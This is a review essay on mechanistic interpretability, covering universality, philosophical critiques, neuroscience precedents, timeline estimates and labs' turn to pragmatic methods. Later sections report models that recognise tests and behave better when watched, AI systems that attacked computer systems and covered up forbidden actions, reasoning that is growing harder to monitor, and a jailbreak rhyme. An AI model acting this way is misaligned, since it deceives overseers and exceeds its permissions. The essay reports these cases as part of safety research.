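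*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) ablated parts of language models and measured how well the models still predicted brain responses. Removing the parameters important to all the languages worsened predictions for English, Chinese and French. Removing those important to one language worsened predictions most for its native speakers. This is consistent with models and brains both combining a shared core with some specialisation. But the lesions were in the models, so they show which parameters help predict brain responses, not whether the brain does the same computation. Very different models can predict the brain about equally well, as the deep networks and Gabor filters did for V1.

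### What survives when a new model arrives

The more mechanisms recur across models, the more of what researchers know about current models will apply to future ones. Gurnee and colleagues expect that, if universality is largely true, researchers could build something like a periodic table of circuits and look up each new model's parts in it. If every model has different circuits, spending years explaining one model by hand makes little sense, and researchers would do better to develop automatic methods that they can rerun on each new model.

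Whether a finding about one network carries over to another depends on the kind of finding. If a team labelled 10,000 typical neurons in GPT-2 medium, only about 130 of the labels would carry over to a copy trained from another seed, and probably fewer to a different architecture. An explanation of an algorithm may apply more widely. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes while the parts that carried it out changed, much as crabs produce the same stomach rhythm with different currents. A researcher would still have to find the parts again in each model, but would know which algorithm to look for.

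Universality would clearly fail if explanations of one network didn't help explain another. To check, researchers could explain a behaviour in one network and then, before looking inside an equally capable second network, predict which features it contains and what changing those features will do. If these predictions are no better than guesses based on the behaviour alone, the explanation applies only to the first network. Researchers should also count the networks in which an expected feature doesn't appear, since Schaeffer and colleagues found the weakness in the grid-cell results by training many networks that could path-integrate without developing grid cells.

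## Whether trained networks can have a natural science

An explanation can carry over from one network to another only if someone can explain the first one. Some researchers doubt that people can explain large networks, and others think biology is the wrong science to copy. Both groups rely mostly on argument, but findings about networks and nervous systems are relevant to several of their claims.

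### A natural science of mathematical objects

Formal sciences such as algebra study abstract systems, mainly by proof, while natural sciences study the physical world by observation and experiment. A trained network is an abstract object, a mathematical function made by people, but researchers seldom learn how it works by proving theorems about it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore calls interpretability a "strange science", a natural science whose objects are both artificial and formal. Unlike physicists, who look for equations that fit their observations, interpretability researchers already have the exact equations and do experiments to find out what those equations accomplish.

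Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, so they regard its internal steps as an explanation of its behaviour that researchers can extract. They call a description explanatorily faithful if its steps match the network's activity at each layer, as well as its outputs. By this standard, the algorithm that uses g1 and g2 doesn't explain the counting network for XOR, although it gives the same output as the network for all four inputs.

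They also adapt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and researchers must be able to insert the pattern to make the network respond to one input as if it were another. The neuron h3 copies an input but has an outgoing weight of zero, so it passes only the first test. Claude's features for US states do well on all three, since activating the California features on the Dallas prompt made Claude answer "Sacramento".

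Even if researchers can extract an explanation, people may not be able to follow it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a network's behaviour but no human could grasp. Under their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, such concepts are rare or absent. According to the strong form of the principle, people could understand everything important about a network's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. Both forms apply to systems within some limit of complexity, which nobody has yet defined.

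Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument that the principle is true, but they do draw a parallel with computers, any one of which can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. The parallel gives little support, because simulating a system isn't the same as understanding it. With enough paper, a person could work through every multiplication in a language model and learn nothing about how it answers questions. The networks that do modular addition are better evidence, although they are very small. Few people would think of adding whole numbers by placing them around several circles, but once researchers had found the method, other people could follow it.

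The strong form is hard to refute, because anyone who fails to understand a network may just need more time. The weak form should be easier to test, but it depends on how researchers measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest explained variance, but this is risky because the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested explained most of the variance while missing most of the features. A better test would give people a fixed time to study an explanation of a network, then ask them to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs and after interventions. If they repeatedly did no better than people who had studied only the network's behaviour, that would count against the weak form, though the explanations might also be bad.

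### The recipe and the trained weights

Kording, one of the two researchers behind the microprocessor study, later argued that people may be trying to understand the wrong thing. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Engineers understand that code, teach it to students and adapt it to new problems. After training, the network consists of millions of weights that nobody understands in this way. The compact explanation is therefore the architecture, the objective that training optimises, and the learning rule that changes the weights.

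Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the weights of a trained network have a short description, and they use two games to explain why. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have long tried to reduce Go to rules, without much success. They think any small set of rules for Go would leave out a lot of useful information. Recognising objects seems similar, because so much of it depends on arbitrary facts. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and one in a famous song is red. Nobody could derive these facts from a principle. In 2019, engineers could not readily compress networks trained on a standard set of photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions were unreadable.

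This is a good reason to expect a complete account of a large model to be very long, but a weaker reason to expect that there is no short account of how the model uses the facts it stores. For example, a list of state capitals can't be derived from a principle, but a model could use the same two steps for every state, going from a city to its state and then to the capital. Networks may not keep facts and procedures this separate, and researchers can only find out by looking inside them.

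Lillicrap and Kording suggest that success would mean having a language for describing trained networks that was good enough for researchers to write a strong Go player directly, without training it. They accept that this might happen one day, since other seemingly impossible things have, but also that it might be provably impossible, or that only a system more intelligent than people could understand such a network.

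Explaining a network by its training recipe instead of its weights is like explaining an organism by its evolution instead of its anatomy. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson uses terms from the philosophy of science to distinguish etiological explanations, which trace the causes that led to something, from constitutive explanations, which describe the parts that produce it and how they interact. Natural selection explains why animals have hearts, but a surgeon repairing a heart needs to know where its valves are. Thompson concludes that Lillicrap and Kording have shown which questions are easiest to answer, not what it means to understand a network.

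The recipe is also not a compact explanation, because it has to include the training data. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can convey the data in a form people would understand. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises the question of whether every description of how vision works must include a full set of training photographs, and expresses the hope that a short list of the properties shared by all good sets of weights could take their place.

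Another problem is that the same training recipe can produce different mechanisms. Copies of GPT-2 trained from different starting weights had few neurons in common, and models of the fly's visual system with the same wiring and task differed in which direction of motion their T4c cells preferred. The recipe can explain what such models have in common, but finding out which direction T4c cells prefer in one of them requires examining that model. Adding the exact starting weights and the order of the training examples would in principle determine the result, but the explanation would then amount to training the network again.

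### Physics as the model

In 2021 Olah contrasted biology analogies with physics analogies, which often encourage researchers to look at the big picture. Some people think that is the better approach. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that scientists generally study complex systems through their higher-level properties, because such systems don't reduce easily to simple mechanisms. *Interpretability through two lenses*, a 2025 essay, expresses hope for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models.

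Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) develop this view furthest in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would predict broad statistics of training, such as how fast errors fall, without following every weight. Their evidence includes simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, simple laws that hold in real networks, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems.

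One of these laws concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the network's error curves as the weights change. Take a single weight x whose error is ½·s·x², where s is the sharpness. The error is lowest at x = 0. Each training step moves x against the slope, which is s·x, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

new x = x − η·s·x = (1 − η·s)·x

If η = 0.1 and s = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x overshoots zero but still gets closer to it. If s = 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so x moves further from zero. The boundary between these outcomes is s = 2/η, which is 20 here. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed that the sharpness of real networks tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near that value. Later researchers found that training doesn't usually fail at that point because the error in a real network isn't exactly quadratic,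 and the oscillations push the weights towards regions where it curves less.

This is a precise prediction about networks, and making it doesn't require knowing what any neuron does. Related theory now also lets engineers choose a learning rate on a small model and use it for a much larger one, if they scale the network's other settings correctly.

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of networks and interpretability to be the biology. They describe interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" that depends on human judgement. They think this is natural because meaning is hard to capture in equations. Nobody can write a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, for example. For the same reason, they expect learning mechanics alone to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning.

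In this partnership, interpretability researchers find phenomena for theorists to explain. The circles in modular addition have already inspired mathematical work on why training produces them. Theorists could in turn work out when the usual assumptions of interpretability hold, such as that features are directions. Simon and colleagues also hope that a theory of training will do for interpretability what evolution did for biology. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they emphasise how a network forms, but they don't suggest giving up on studying its internal structure.

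"Largely qualitative" seems fair. Interpretability researchers do take measurements, but mostly of how well a description fits, and they have few laws that predict what they will find in a new network. One exception is McCracken and colleagues' prediction that the number of circles grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

Lillicrap and Kording had already objected to the comparison with physics. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. But each cell in a brain may be unique, and its connections can reflect the animal's whole life. This is a strong reason to doubt that a few variables can describe what a trained network computes. The objection matters less in learning mechanics, where the goal is mostly to predict averages over training.

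A reader of *Interpretability through two lenses* objected on more practical grounds that if a one-sentence rhyme can make a model ignore its safeguards, a quantity averaged over millions of parameters won't reveal that weakness. The reader added that a variable is valuable only if people can use it to steer the model easily and predictably. The first point seems right for rare failures, but the second is too strict, because a theory that predicts how training will go is useful even if people can't use it to steer the finished model.

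### Statistical artefacts and real parts

In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) accuse interpretability researchers of reification, or treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. They mainly compare this research to early intelligence testing. Charles Spearman and others used factor analysis, which summarises many correlated measurements with a few variables called factors. They found one factor across people's scores on many different tests, named it g, and treated it as a real quantity in the mind that caused the scores. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould later argued that this was a mistake, because the method will find a factor in almost any set of correlated data.

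Suppose people take ten tests and the scores on every pair of tests have a correlation of 0.3. A single factor then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10, or 37%, of the variance. One general ability could produce these correlations, but so could hundreds of small, unrelated abilities if each test draws on many of them and the sets overlap. An analyst can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is true.

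Weatherby and colleagues call sparse autoencoders a modern form of factor analysis. They mainly criticize a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which an autoencoder found a feature in Claude that activated for text and images about the Golden Gate Bridge. They consider this success cherry-picked, and say that for every clean example there are hundreds or thousands of senseless ones. They also object that a language model wrote the labels for the features. In a later experiment by other researchers, an automatic label described a space followed by a capital T or D, but was attached to the word "In".

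Other researchers have found evidence for part of the charge. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows mathematically that different training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries, though it proposes changes that make the results more stable. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that these features are a model's standard units. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay, argues that weak claims about features are probably true and strong ones probably false. It warns that if the strong claims are false, listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe may not work. Autoencoders also find seemingly interpretable features in networks with random weights.

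The best reply to Weatherby and colleagues is that interpretability researchers can intervene on the networks they study. Spearman could not raise somebody's g and see what changed. When Anthropic's researchers held the bridge feature at a fixed value and asked Claude what it was, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers swapped one state's features for another's, and the answer changed as they expected.

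The reply has limits, because steering a model with a feature doesn't show that the feature is one of the model's own parts. A researcher could also average the model's activity over texts about the bridge, subtract the average for other texts, and push the model in the direction of the difference. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page at Stanford University, mentions the paper AxBench, which reports that simple methods steer models better than sparse autoencoders do, and a response to it, which reports that autoencoders can do better. If the simple methods work as well, successful steering gives no special support to the autoencoder's list of parts.

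An intervention can create the effect it seems to reveal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how intervening on a combination of neurons can change the output by activating a different pathway from the one researchers meant to test. Suppose neuron a is 1 when a property is present and 0 otherwise, but has no effect on the output. Neuron b does affect the output, but is always 0 in normal use. A researcher proposes that the direction (1, 1) represents the property, and copies the activity along that direction from an input with the property, where (a, b) = (1, 0), to one without it, where both are 0. The result is (0.5, 0.5), and the output changes because b is now 0.5. Removing the activity along that direction from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which also changes the output. The direction therefore appears to pass all three of Harding's tests, although the network never uses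 the property at that point.

The researcher could catch this mistake by changing a and b separately, or by noticing the unusual value of b. The Dallas experiment is less open to the objection, because the researchers took the California features from an ordinary run on another prompt. But each intervention supports only the features it changed, and gives little evidence for the millions of others in a dictionary or for their labels.

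### Discovery strategies from the life sciences

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend using the comparison with biology to guide research methods. They write that most research on explaining AI follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which each tool answers a narrow question, such as which parts of an input influenced one decision. They argue that researchers can't learn how the system works as a whole, or what it will do in a new situation, by collecting more of these answers. They think society needs this broader understanding for safety, and cite a 2021 European proposal that would require people overseeing high-risk AI to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system.

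They recommend combining several strategies from the life sciences. Researchers divide a behaviour into simpler functions (decomposition), find the parts that carry them out (localisation), and rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). They repeat these steps, using more than one kind of evidence to check and revise each claim.

The main example is the work on curve detectors in InceptionV1, which ended with researchers setting the circuit's weights by hand. The circuit covers five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe it. Striped filters combine into early lines, which combine into lines and early curves. The lines and early curves then combine into curves. The researchers also tested whether the neurons recognised a particular set of curved objects rather than curves in general. They showed the network artificial curves with different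 fills and colours, and the neurons still responded.

This example is also a partial answer to Lillicrap and Kording, because at least one piece of a trained network has a short description from which somebody could build a working copy. It is a small piece, though, and curves are much simpler than most of what a network has to learn.

This kind of work can also help to predict failures. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, mistook an apple for a phone when somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed the weakness in advance.

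They also answer several objections. Large models have too many parameters to study one by one, but researchers look for patterns that involve many parameters and often recur. People may lack the right concepts, but biologists have repeatedly invented new ones for unfamiliar systems. This is a fuller argument for explanatory optimism than Ayonrinde and Jaburi give, but it shows only that people have found useful descriptions, not that they could understand everything important.

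Perhaps the hardest objection is that biologists don't fully understand living systems either. Kästner and Crook give three reasons to expect more success with AI. Researchers know a network's architecture, training data and weights, they can run any experiment they like, and they can choose to build networks that are easier to study. The microprocessor study weakens the first reason, because complete information about the chip was not enough to explain it. It does less to weaken the second, because its only interventions were crude lesions. The third reason may be the strongest, because biologists can seldom redesign an organism to make it easier to understand, but it helps only if developers are willing to use networks built to be easier to study.

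The case for these strategies doesn't depend on networks being like organisms, since engineers also take unfamiliar machines apart, locate functions and build copies. Kästner and Crook add a reason to coordinate them. A feature that appears in recordings, has the expected connections, responds correctly to new stimuli and works in a rebuilt circuit is much less likely to be an artefact than one that only helps an autoencoder reconstruct activity.

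### Disputes about facts and disputes about explanation

Experiments could help settle several of these disagreements. Lillicrap and Kording's doubt about short descriptions would weaken if researchers could use an explanation to write larger and larger parts of a capable network by hand. The charge of reification would weaken if separate methods and training runs kept finding the same features, and if interventions on randomly chosen features, not just the best examples, had the effects their labels imply. Alien concepts would become a serious worry if people with good tools and plenty of time could not learn to predict what some important parts of a network do. None of these results would be final, because a failure might only mean that nobody has found the right method yet.

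Other disagreements are about what counts as an explanation. No experiment can show whether the recipe or the weights are the real explanation of a network, because they are relevant to different questions. Thompson suggests stating both the phenomenon to explain and the range of systems the answer should cover. For example, we would explain why image networks in general develop striped filters by looking at training and data, but explain why a particular model called an apple a phone by looking at that model's parts.

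How much detail an explanation needs is also partly a choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. "Exactly one input is on" explains the XOR network well enough for someone wiring two ordinary light switches, but not for someone installing dimmers, because it doesn't cover inputs of 0.5.

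The dispute over whether features are real is partly about facts and partly about standards for explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the one explanation that matches what happens inside the network, while *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view that a useful explanation is enough. If two explanations predict different results for some possible intervention, an experiment can decide between them, and both sides should accept the result. The question of which explanation is true becomes purely philosophical only if they predict the same results for every possible intervention.

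## What the precedents imply about how long understanding takes

The history of biology and neuroscience suggests that explaining large neural networks could take decades, if it is possible at all. Forecasters often start with similar past cases, called a reference class, and then adjust for what is different about the new one. Neuroscientists found the wiring behind direction selectivity in the retina 46 years after they found the algorithm, and they mapped the worm's neural signals 37 years after they mapped its wiring. Olshausen and Field estimated that people understood about 15% of V1 after 46 years of work. The minimal cell had 149 unexplained genes in 2016 and has roughly 65 now. If that number keeps halving at the same rate, it will reach one about 60 years after biologists built the cell.

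None of these projects is finished, so the figures are minimums. But people tend to remember slow projects as warnings and forget the problems that scientists solved quickly. Biologists completed the table of the genetic code in 1966, 13 years after the discovery of DNA's structure. That table has only 64 entries, and a large network is probably more like V1 than like the code, but an estimate based on the code would be much shorter.

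How far the slow cases apply to interpretability depends mostly on why they were slow. Interpretability researchers can skip most of the delay if neuroscientists spent most of those decades waiting for data, but complete data will help much less if neuroscientists were mainly short of ideas.

### Delays that complete access removes

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah lists six advantages of studying neural networks instead of brains, while admitting to knowing little about neuroscience. Most of these advantages remove something that slowed neuroscientists.

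Researchers can record every neuron's response in a trained network to as many inputs as they like, often millions of natural images, and anyone who forgot to measure something can go back to the same neurons. Complete recording removes the bias towards active cells that affected experiments on V1. Researchers still have to choose the inputs, though, and a million ordinary photographs may not include one that triggers a rare behaviour.

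Researchers also have all the network's weights, including the signs and strengths of connections that the worm's wiring diagram lacked. Olah thinks people who are willing to look can read algorithms directly off the weights, though this is "tricky". Much of the time spent on direction selectivity went to waiting for better microscopes, and researchers who already have the weights don't have that wait.

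Image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so they have far fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah puts human V1 at about 150 million neurons and the early layers of InceptionV1 at about 1,000. At an hour per neuron and 2,000 working hours a year, one person could study the 1,000 in six months, while V1 would take 75,000 years. The advantage is smaller in language models, which reuse their weights for every token but still have many neurons. Even the medium-sized GPT-2 has 98,304, which would take one person 49 years.

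The next advantage is that a program can design an image to excite a neuron. Olah and colleagues did this with the curve detectors. The program starts from random noise, so whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the neuron's activity. If a whole dog's head appears, the neuron probably detects more than an ear. Hubel and Wiesel, by contrast, found the right stimulus for a V1 cell by accident. Neuroscientists can now design stimuli with a trained network that imitates a cell, but Olah points out that parts of the resulting image may excite only the imitation. The method is harder to use on language models because a program can't adjust a word slightly, as it can a pixel.

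Researchers can intervene on a trained network easily and precisely. Olah cites work in which David Bau and colleagues removed trees and windows from a network's generated images by ablating neurons, and in which Jacob Hilton and colleagues made a game-playing agent blind to one kind of enemy without harming its other skills. Neuroscientists can silence or activate neurons with light, but they have had that tool for only part of their field's history. More than fifty years passed between Barlow and Levick's experiments and the one in which retina researchers removed the starburst cells' directional preference without killing the cells.

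Finally, everyone can study the same network. Olah's colleagues all knew a particular neuron in InceptionV1 as a car detector, and Olah could recognise neurons in pictures that other researchers posted online. Neuroscientists lose access to a cell when the animal dies or the electrode comes out, and they have to work out whether a cell in the next animal is of the same type, which took many years for the mouse's ganglion cells. But this advantage applies only to networks that people can download. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters regrets that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's neuron methods work on companies' private models. Olah adds that network experiments harm no animals and don't need an ethics board's approval.

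These advantages all help with getting data or running experiments, but neuroscientists have also lost years to faulty inference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several problems found in brain imaging. More data would have helped with drawing conclusions from small samples, but not with standard statistical procedures that produced too many false positives, or with inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region that takes part in several.

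Interpretability has also had delays of this second kind, in which researchers already had the data they needed. They had every weight of the networks that do modular addition, yet in 2025 they were still revising explanations published in 2023. Cammarata and Olah found their famous example of superposition in 2019, but Cammarata decided only years later that they had misread it.

### Scale and turnover

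Networks also have disadvantages that the retina and the worm don't, including their size. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He adds that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, of which 30 million would be at most 3%.

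Checking a billion features for one minute each would take about 8,300 working years. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering networks. They would need 42 to 83 years, and would end up with a list of labels that doesn't explain how the features interact. A billion features form about 500 million billion pairs. Nobody proposes to do this by hand, and Anthropic's researchers already use a language model to label features.

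People also use models in more complicated ways. An image network gives one answer per picture, but a language model working as an agent may write thousands of tokens, call other programs, and act on the results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives this as one reason full reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. Explaining how the model picks one token covers only one step of such a run.

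The other disadvantage is that developers keep replacing the models. Researchers at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, were auditing Claude Opus 4.6 by early 2026, and were writing about Claude Mythos 5.2 by that December. A salamander's retina, by contrast, works today as it did in 1965. Brains vary too, but a region such as the substantia nigra, in the midbrain, is in about the same place and does much the same job in everyone, so knowledge about it accumulates.

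Suppose explaining a model takes 30 months, a new model appears every six months, and 80% of the findings about each model still hold for the next. When the explanation is finished, the current model is five generations newer, and only 33% of the findings apply to it (0.8⁵). If 95% carried over each time, 77% would still apply. The speed of the work therefore matters less if universality is true.

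### An illustrative estimate

A simple formula combines the saved waiting time with the time that researchers still need for thinking. Suppose that a precedent took T years. Researchers spent a share f of that time waiting for data that people now get s times faster, and spent the rest thinking, which now goes a times faster. The same task would then take

time = T · [(1 − f)/a + f/s]

The inputs are invented, though T = 60 is close to the age of research on direction selectivity. With f = 0.8, s = 100 and a = 1, the 48 years of waiting shrink to about six months and the 12 years of thinking don't change, for a total of about 12.5 years. If thinking also goes five times faster, the total falls to about 2.9 years. The next table varies the inputs of the 12.5-year example.

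| Change to the example | Years |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Data arrive 1,000 times faster, not 100 | 12.0 |
| Data arrive only 10 times faster | 16.8 |
| Waiting took 50% of the time, not 80% | 30.3 |
| Waiting took 95% of the time | 3.6 |
| Thinking goes five times faster | 2.9 |
| Thinking goes five times faster, but data only 10 times | 7.2 |
| The precedent took 120 years | 25.0 |

Getting data even faster barely helps, because almost all the remaining time is spent thinking. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The total time depends mainly on how much of the old delay was spent waiting for data and on whether anyone can speed up the thinking. With data arriving 100 times faster, thinking would have to become more than 25 times faster before waiting again took up most of the time.

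The value of f is hard to measure even for a well-documented case. Finding the wiring behind direction selectivity took 46 years, and the automated electron microscope didn't exist for the first 39, which makes f about 0.85. If we also count the years spent collecting and tracing the images as waiting, f is 1. With s = 100 and a = 1, f = 0.85 gives 7.3 years and f = 1 gives less than six months.

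The formula also ignores the thinking that neuroscientists did while they waited. Suppose they did 20 years' worth of necessary thinking during the 48 years of waiting. The task then needs 32 years of thinking, not 12, and complete data reduces the total only to about 32.5 years. This omission makes the estimate too optimistic and could easily be its largest error.

Another assumption is that explaining a language model takes as much work as explaining the precedent. If it takes five times as much work of every kind, the 2.9 years become 14.4. No one fully understands the retina or V1 yet, so the true T for a full understanding of either is unknown and could be far more than 60.

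The formula also assumes that ideas arrive steadily with effort. If everything depends on one missing idea that is equally likely to come at any time, with an average wait of 12 years, there is a 22% chance of finding it within three years and a 14% chance of still waiting after 24. Adding researchers shortens the average wait only if they look in different places, and it may not help if they all share the same wrong assumption. The formula is more useful for comparing reasons for delay than for predicting a date.

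### Forecasts and changes of aim

Amodei said in 2025 that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan for models. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The reasons for optimism were recent success in tracing circuits and an exercise in which one team hid a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

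An MRI scan lets a doctor find a tumour without knowing how the brain works, so full understanding could take much longer even if this forecast is right. The forecast is based on about a year of rapid progress, and Amodei runs a company that hoped to profit from interpretability. He worried most that even five years might be too long, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

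Around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from fully reverse-engineering networks to solving practical problems. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress towards the larger goal. Besides superposition, it cited self-repair, which makes ablations hard to interpret, and the errors in sparse autoencoders' reconstructions, which showed no sign of disappearing. Models built to be interpretable were still too expensive to compete with the most capable ones.

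The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For about the first six months, they mainly tried to improve the reconstructions, and they now think they learned little about whether the method would ever fully explain a model. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected a classifier built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. But autoencoders were useful for finding things to investigate that nobody had thought of.

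The team's main example of success came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, largely because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted the model's activity on a prompt about talking to a real user from its activity on a prompt about being tested, then subtracted the result from its activity during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that research aimed at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

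The example shows that people can use a system's internals while understanding very little of them. Medicine has similar cases. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve through about twenty electrodes in place of thousands of sensory cells. Many deaf people can follow speech with one, though nobody can fully explain how the brain understands speech. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* mentions that neurosurgeons have long evoked vivid experiences by passing small currents into the brain. Someone with an implant can report whether it works, but a safety team looking for deception can't rely on the model's own report, so it needs other ways to check a partial explanation.

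In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published a year later, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of models at other levels of abstraction. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and it was more urgent to find out why Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

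Another reason was that models' written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to what they were doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey reports that tools which translate a model's activity into text now form the basis of monitors at Anthropic but aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence, so progress is still well short of the goal for 2027.

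These decisions aren't direct forecasts of how long full understanding will take, because a team that expected to succeed in 12 years would still change direction if it needed results in five. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the chance that AI will match human abilities in two to five years. The two decisions also aren't independent, because the first team took its main example from the second. The reported disappointment is better evidence, because both teams had seriously tried the ambitious approach.

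Some researchers think the change of aim is a mistake. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* writes that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and would have worked worse under a ten-year deadline. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical steps. Both could be right if small steps account for most progress but a full understanding of networks needs a rarer kind of idea.

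Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, still argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour in a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand such a circuit in a day. However, these circuits come from new models that the team trained to have very few connections, not from existing models. Gao also reports that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of.

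Gao next wants to make an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model OpenAI released in 2018, and hopes researchers would learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls this line of work "a very ambitious bet", with a long way to go before anyone fully understands the most powerful models. A reader of Gao's essay doubts that anyone could, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that might change the answer.

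Cammarata is the most optimistic, and expects people to be able to study networks' own neurons and circuits quickly, with AI agents running the experiments. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The newer estimate for Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of poles have one main job. The models, tools and units changed between the two figures, so they don't measure a rate of progress. But they show that a low score can reflect weak tools, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the zeros that Gao reports.

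In 2026, Cammarata also called a retrained and improved version of InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network that "I feel I mostly understand". Cammarata had begun studying InceptionV1's circuits at least seven years earlier, although much of the field had moved on to language models in the meantime. A leading researcher therefore took years to feel that way about an image network that is small by current standards, even with complete data.

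### How much of the work AI can do

Of the formula's inputs, researchers can most hope to change the speed of thinking, by having AI systems do more of the thinking. AI agents already wrote and tested the neuron descriptions in Goodfire's study, and Google DeepMind reports that some kinds of investigation are now systematic enough for agents to carry out.

Some of the best evidence comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe in words a list of numbers from inside the original model, and the other to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards a close reconstruction, so it favors descriptions that mention whatever the numbers represent.

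During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

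The test was fair because the researchers had planted the flaw themselves and knew the right answer. But flaws that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find. The method's training also doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so people still have to check them. And the method shows what a model represents at one point but not how the model computed it, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for full understanding.

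Agents that work faster can also make mistakes faster. Suppose that agents test a million proposed explanations, of which 1% are true. If the tests accept 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, the agents will report 8,000 true explanations and 49,500 false ones. The automatic scores that Heap and colleagues studied had a similar weakness, since features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones. If the tests accepted only 0.01% of the false explanations and still accepted 80% of the true ones, about 1% of the reported explanations would be false. Making the tests stricter may therefore help more than adding agents.

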